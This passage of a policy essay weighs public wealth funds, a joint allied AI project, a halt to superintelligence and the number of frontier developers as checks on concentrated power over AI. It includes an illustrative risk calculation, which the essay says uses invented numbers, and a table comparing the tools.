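In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest on behalf of citizens and give them a share of the gains from AI. Alaska has long similarly paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil money. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed giving the public a stake in AI companies.

The best argument for such plans is that if AI does most of the work, people may lose their bargaining power along with their wages. Owning part of the AI companies could give them an income that doesn't depend on anyone hiring them. The economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, whom Bologa quotes, argue that market power in AI does "a double harm" by lowering displaced workers' wages while raising AI prices. A dividend would partly compensate people for both.

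A share of the profits does not guarantee an equal share of control, though. If a public fund bought half of Anthropic's ordinary shares, it would have only about 25% of the votes on general shareholder matters, because the founders' special share carries 50.1%. At Meta, no buyer of ordinary shares could outvote Zuckerberg.

Special voting rights for the public could solve that problem, but whoever appointed the fund's managers would then gain influence over the developers. If that person were the president, the stake would bring the government and the companies closer together. Even a fund without votes would change the government's incentives. A 10% stake in a company worth $1.5 trillion is worth $150 billion. A safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the fund $15 billion, so ministers might hesitate to pass it.

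Public ownership is therefore mainly a remedy for unequal gains. It could make concentrated control more tolerable to the people who live under it, and perhaps harder to remove, because voters would receive money from it.

### A joint public-private project

Belfield proposes that the United States, allied democracies and the leading Western companies build frontier AI together. The partners would begin with a pilot project, expand it if it worked, and eventually merge in the remaining separate projects. The closest model is the US-led F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share costs and receive different levels of access, though it is also notorious for delays and overspending.

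Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties. The allied project ranks first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding hostile rivalry, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. The national project ranks first only on security, and the private one only on feasibility. The rankings don't show how large the differences are. If the allied project has almost no chance of happening, its five first places matter little.

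Part of the case has also weakened since 2024. Belfield expected rising costs to make frontier AI unaffordable for almost every company, which would give companies a reason to join. Yet Anthropic alone has since committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases. Governments would now have to offer companies another reason to join, or make access to advanced chips conditional on joining.

A joint project could spread control even if only one organisation trained frontier models. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only if every partner approved it with a cryptographic key, so each partner would have a veto. But the veto would not cover how someone later uses the finished model. If the data centres were in the United States, a president could also send soldiers to take them over, and the allies in the project could do little except protest. Keeping some essential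 equipment in other countries would make their vetoes more credible, but it would also create more places to guard against spies.

### A halt to superintelligence

A halt to development would stop anyone from building the system that could give one company or government an overwhelming advantage. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. In a comment on Cotra's essay, Nate Sharpe asked whether developers could avoid the problem by not building AI that matches human researchers.

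Supporters of a halt can argue that nobody can seize power with a system that doesn't exist, and that it is far easier to stop before building one than to take it away from its owner. They can also argue that a halt would give researchers time to learn how to control such systems and lawmakers time to decide who should control them.

Enforcing a halt would probably mean controlling chips. Governments could require companies to report large training runs, inspect data centres, keep a register of advanced chips, and refuse chips to countries that would not take part. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with six to 59 for each type of sensitive nuclear equipment. This concentration worries competition authorities, but it would make a halt much easier to enforce. If antitrust policy increased the number of advanced chipmakers, inspectors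 would have more companies to monitor.

The main weakness of a halt based on a compute limit is that developers can find more efficient methods. Kimi K2.5, for example, apparently came close to GPT-5 with far less compute. The limit would have to fall every time researchers found such a method, until it covered many ordinary projects. A halt also requires agreement between the United States and China, each of which would suspect the other of cheating. It would also leave existing concentration in place, because today's leading firms would keep their customers, founders would keep their votes, and a president could still use existing models.

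### More rivals or one supervised project

People who want to disperse AI and people who want to centralise it fear different disasters. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) apply the logic of a constitution, which doesn't require anyone to be trustworthy because others can resist them. They would balance power among the people, the state, companies and the most advanced AI systems. They count these systems as a fourth actor because of what the systems do, and don't claim that they are conscious. On this view, having several developers at the same level protects everyone, because governments can switch between them, the developers can inspect one another's models, and one company's mistake about what AI should value need not become everyone's.

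The case for a single project starts with the risk that a developer in a race will lose its place if it pauses for safety testing. Cotra says that keeping several companies level would limit any one company's power but leave less slack for making AI safe. A project without close rivals could stop for a year. It would also have fewer copies of its weights to protect, and fewer people who could steal them or misuse the system. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company's security was likely to stop a criminal syndicate or a malicious insider.

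A rough calculation shows the trade-off between the two risks. Suppose a lone developer has a 20% chance of using its position to seize power, and each additional equal rival halves that chance. Suppose also that every developer has the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe through an accident or stolen weights.

| Number of developers | Chance of a seizure of power | Chance of either disaster, if each developer's accident risk is 3% | The same, if it is 1% |
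|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22.4% | 20.8% |
| 2 | 10% | 15.3% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 5% | 13.3% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 13.7% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 15.2% | 6.1% |

If each developer has a 3% risk of causing an accident, the safest number of developers is three, and if that risk falls to 1%, the safest number rises to five. These percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Making each developer safer also makes it safer to have more of them, so safety rules and competition policy conflict less than they first appear to.

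The calculation probably understates the risk of having more developers, because a tighter race would raise each developer's accident risk. It may also understate the risk of the single project, since a head of government who controlled both the army and the only frontier AI would face fewer obstacles than a company.

The number of developers also doesn't show how many people control each one. Three companies run by founders no one can remove could be more dangerous than one project that needs approval from five governments, a court and its own scientists. The five governments might also agree on something terrible, or never agree on anything. Still, people who favour centralised development should want it to require approval from many parties, and people who favour dispersal should want strong checks inside every company.

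Merging developers is also much easier than separating them again. If a government merged three companies into one project and later changed its mind, it would have to split up the staff, the weights and the data centres, and the people in charge of the project might refuse. That is a good reason to keep developers separate while none has a lasting lead. But the F-35 programme took years to organise, and a tenfold acceleration in research could be over in months, so governments that might want a joint project should negotiate its rules before they need it.

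The table shows what each tool, if enforced, would do about the main ways of gaining or keeping control. "Nothing" means the tool would have no reliable direct effect.

| Tool | Barriers to competitors | Runaway technical lead | AI loyal to one leader | Unchecked leader inside a firm | Influence over the rules | Government and firm combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition law and merger control | Helps | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Helps a little | Nothing |
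| Public compute | Helps a little | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Can worsen it |
| Open-weight release | Helps | Helps a little | Helps a little | Nothing | Nothing | Helps a little |
| Buying from several suppliers | Helps a little | Nothing | Helps | Nothing | Helps a little | Helps a little |
| Selling internal models to anyone | Helps a little | Helps | Nothing | Nothing | Helps a little | Helps a little |
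| Models that obey the law | Nothing | Nothing | Helps | Helps a little | Nothing | Helps |
| Rules for use and loyalty checks | Nothing | Nothing | Helps | Helps a little | Helps a little | Helps a little |
| Access shared among chosen parties | Nothing | Helps a little | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Helps a little |
| Public stake or wealth fund | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing without votes | Can worsen it | Can worsen it |
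| Joint public-private project | Can worsen them | Helps against a single firm | Helps a little | Helps | Can worsen it | Can worsen it |
| Halt to superintelligence | Nothing | Helps | Nothing for existing models | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
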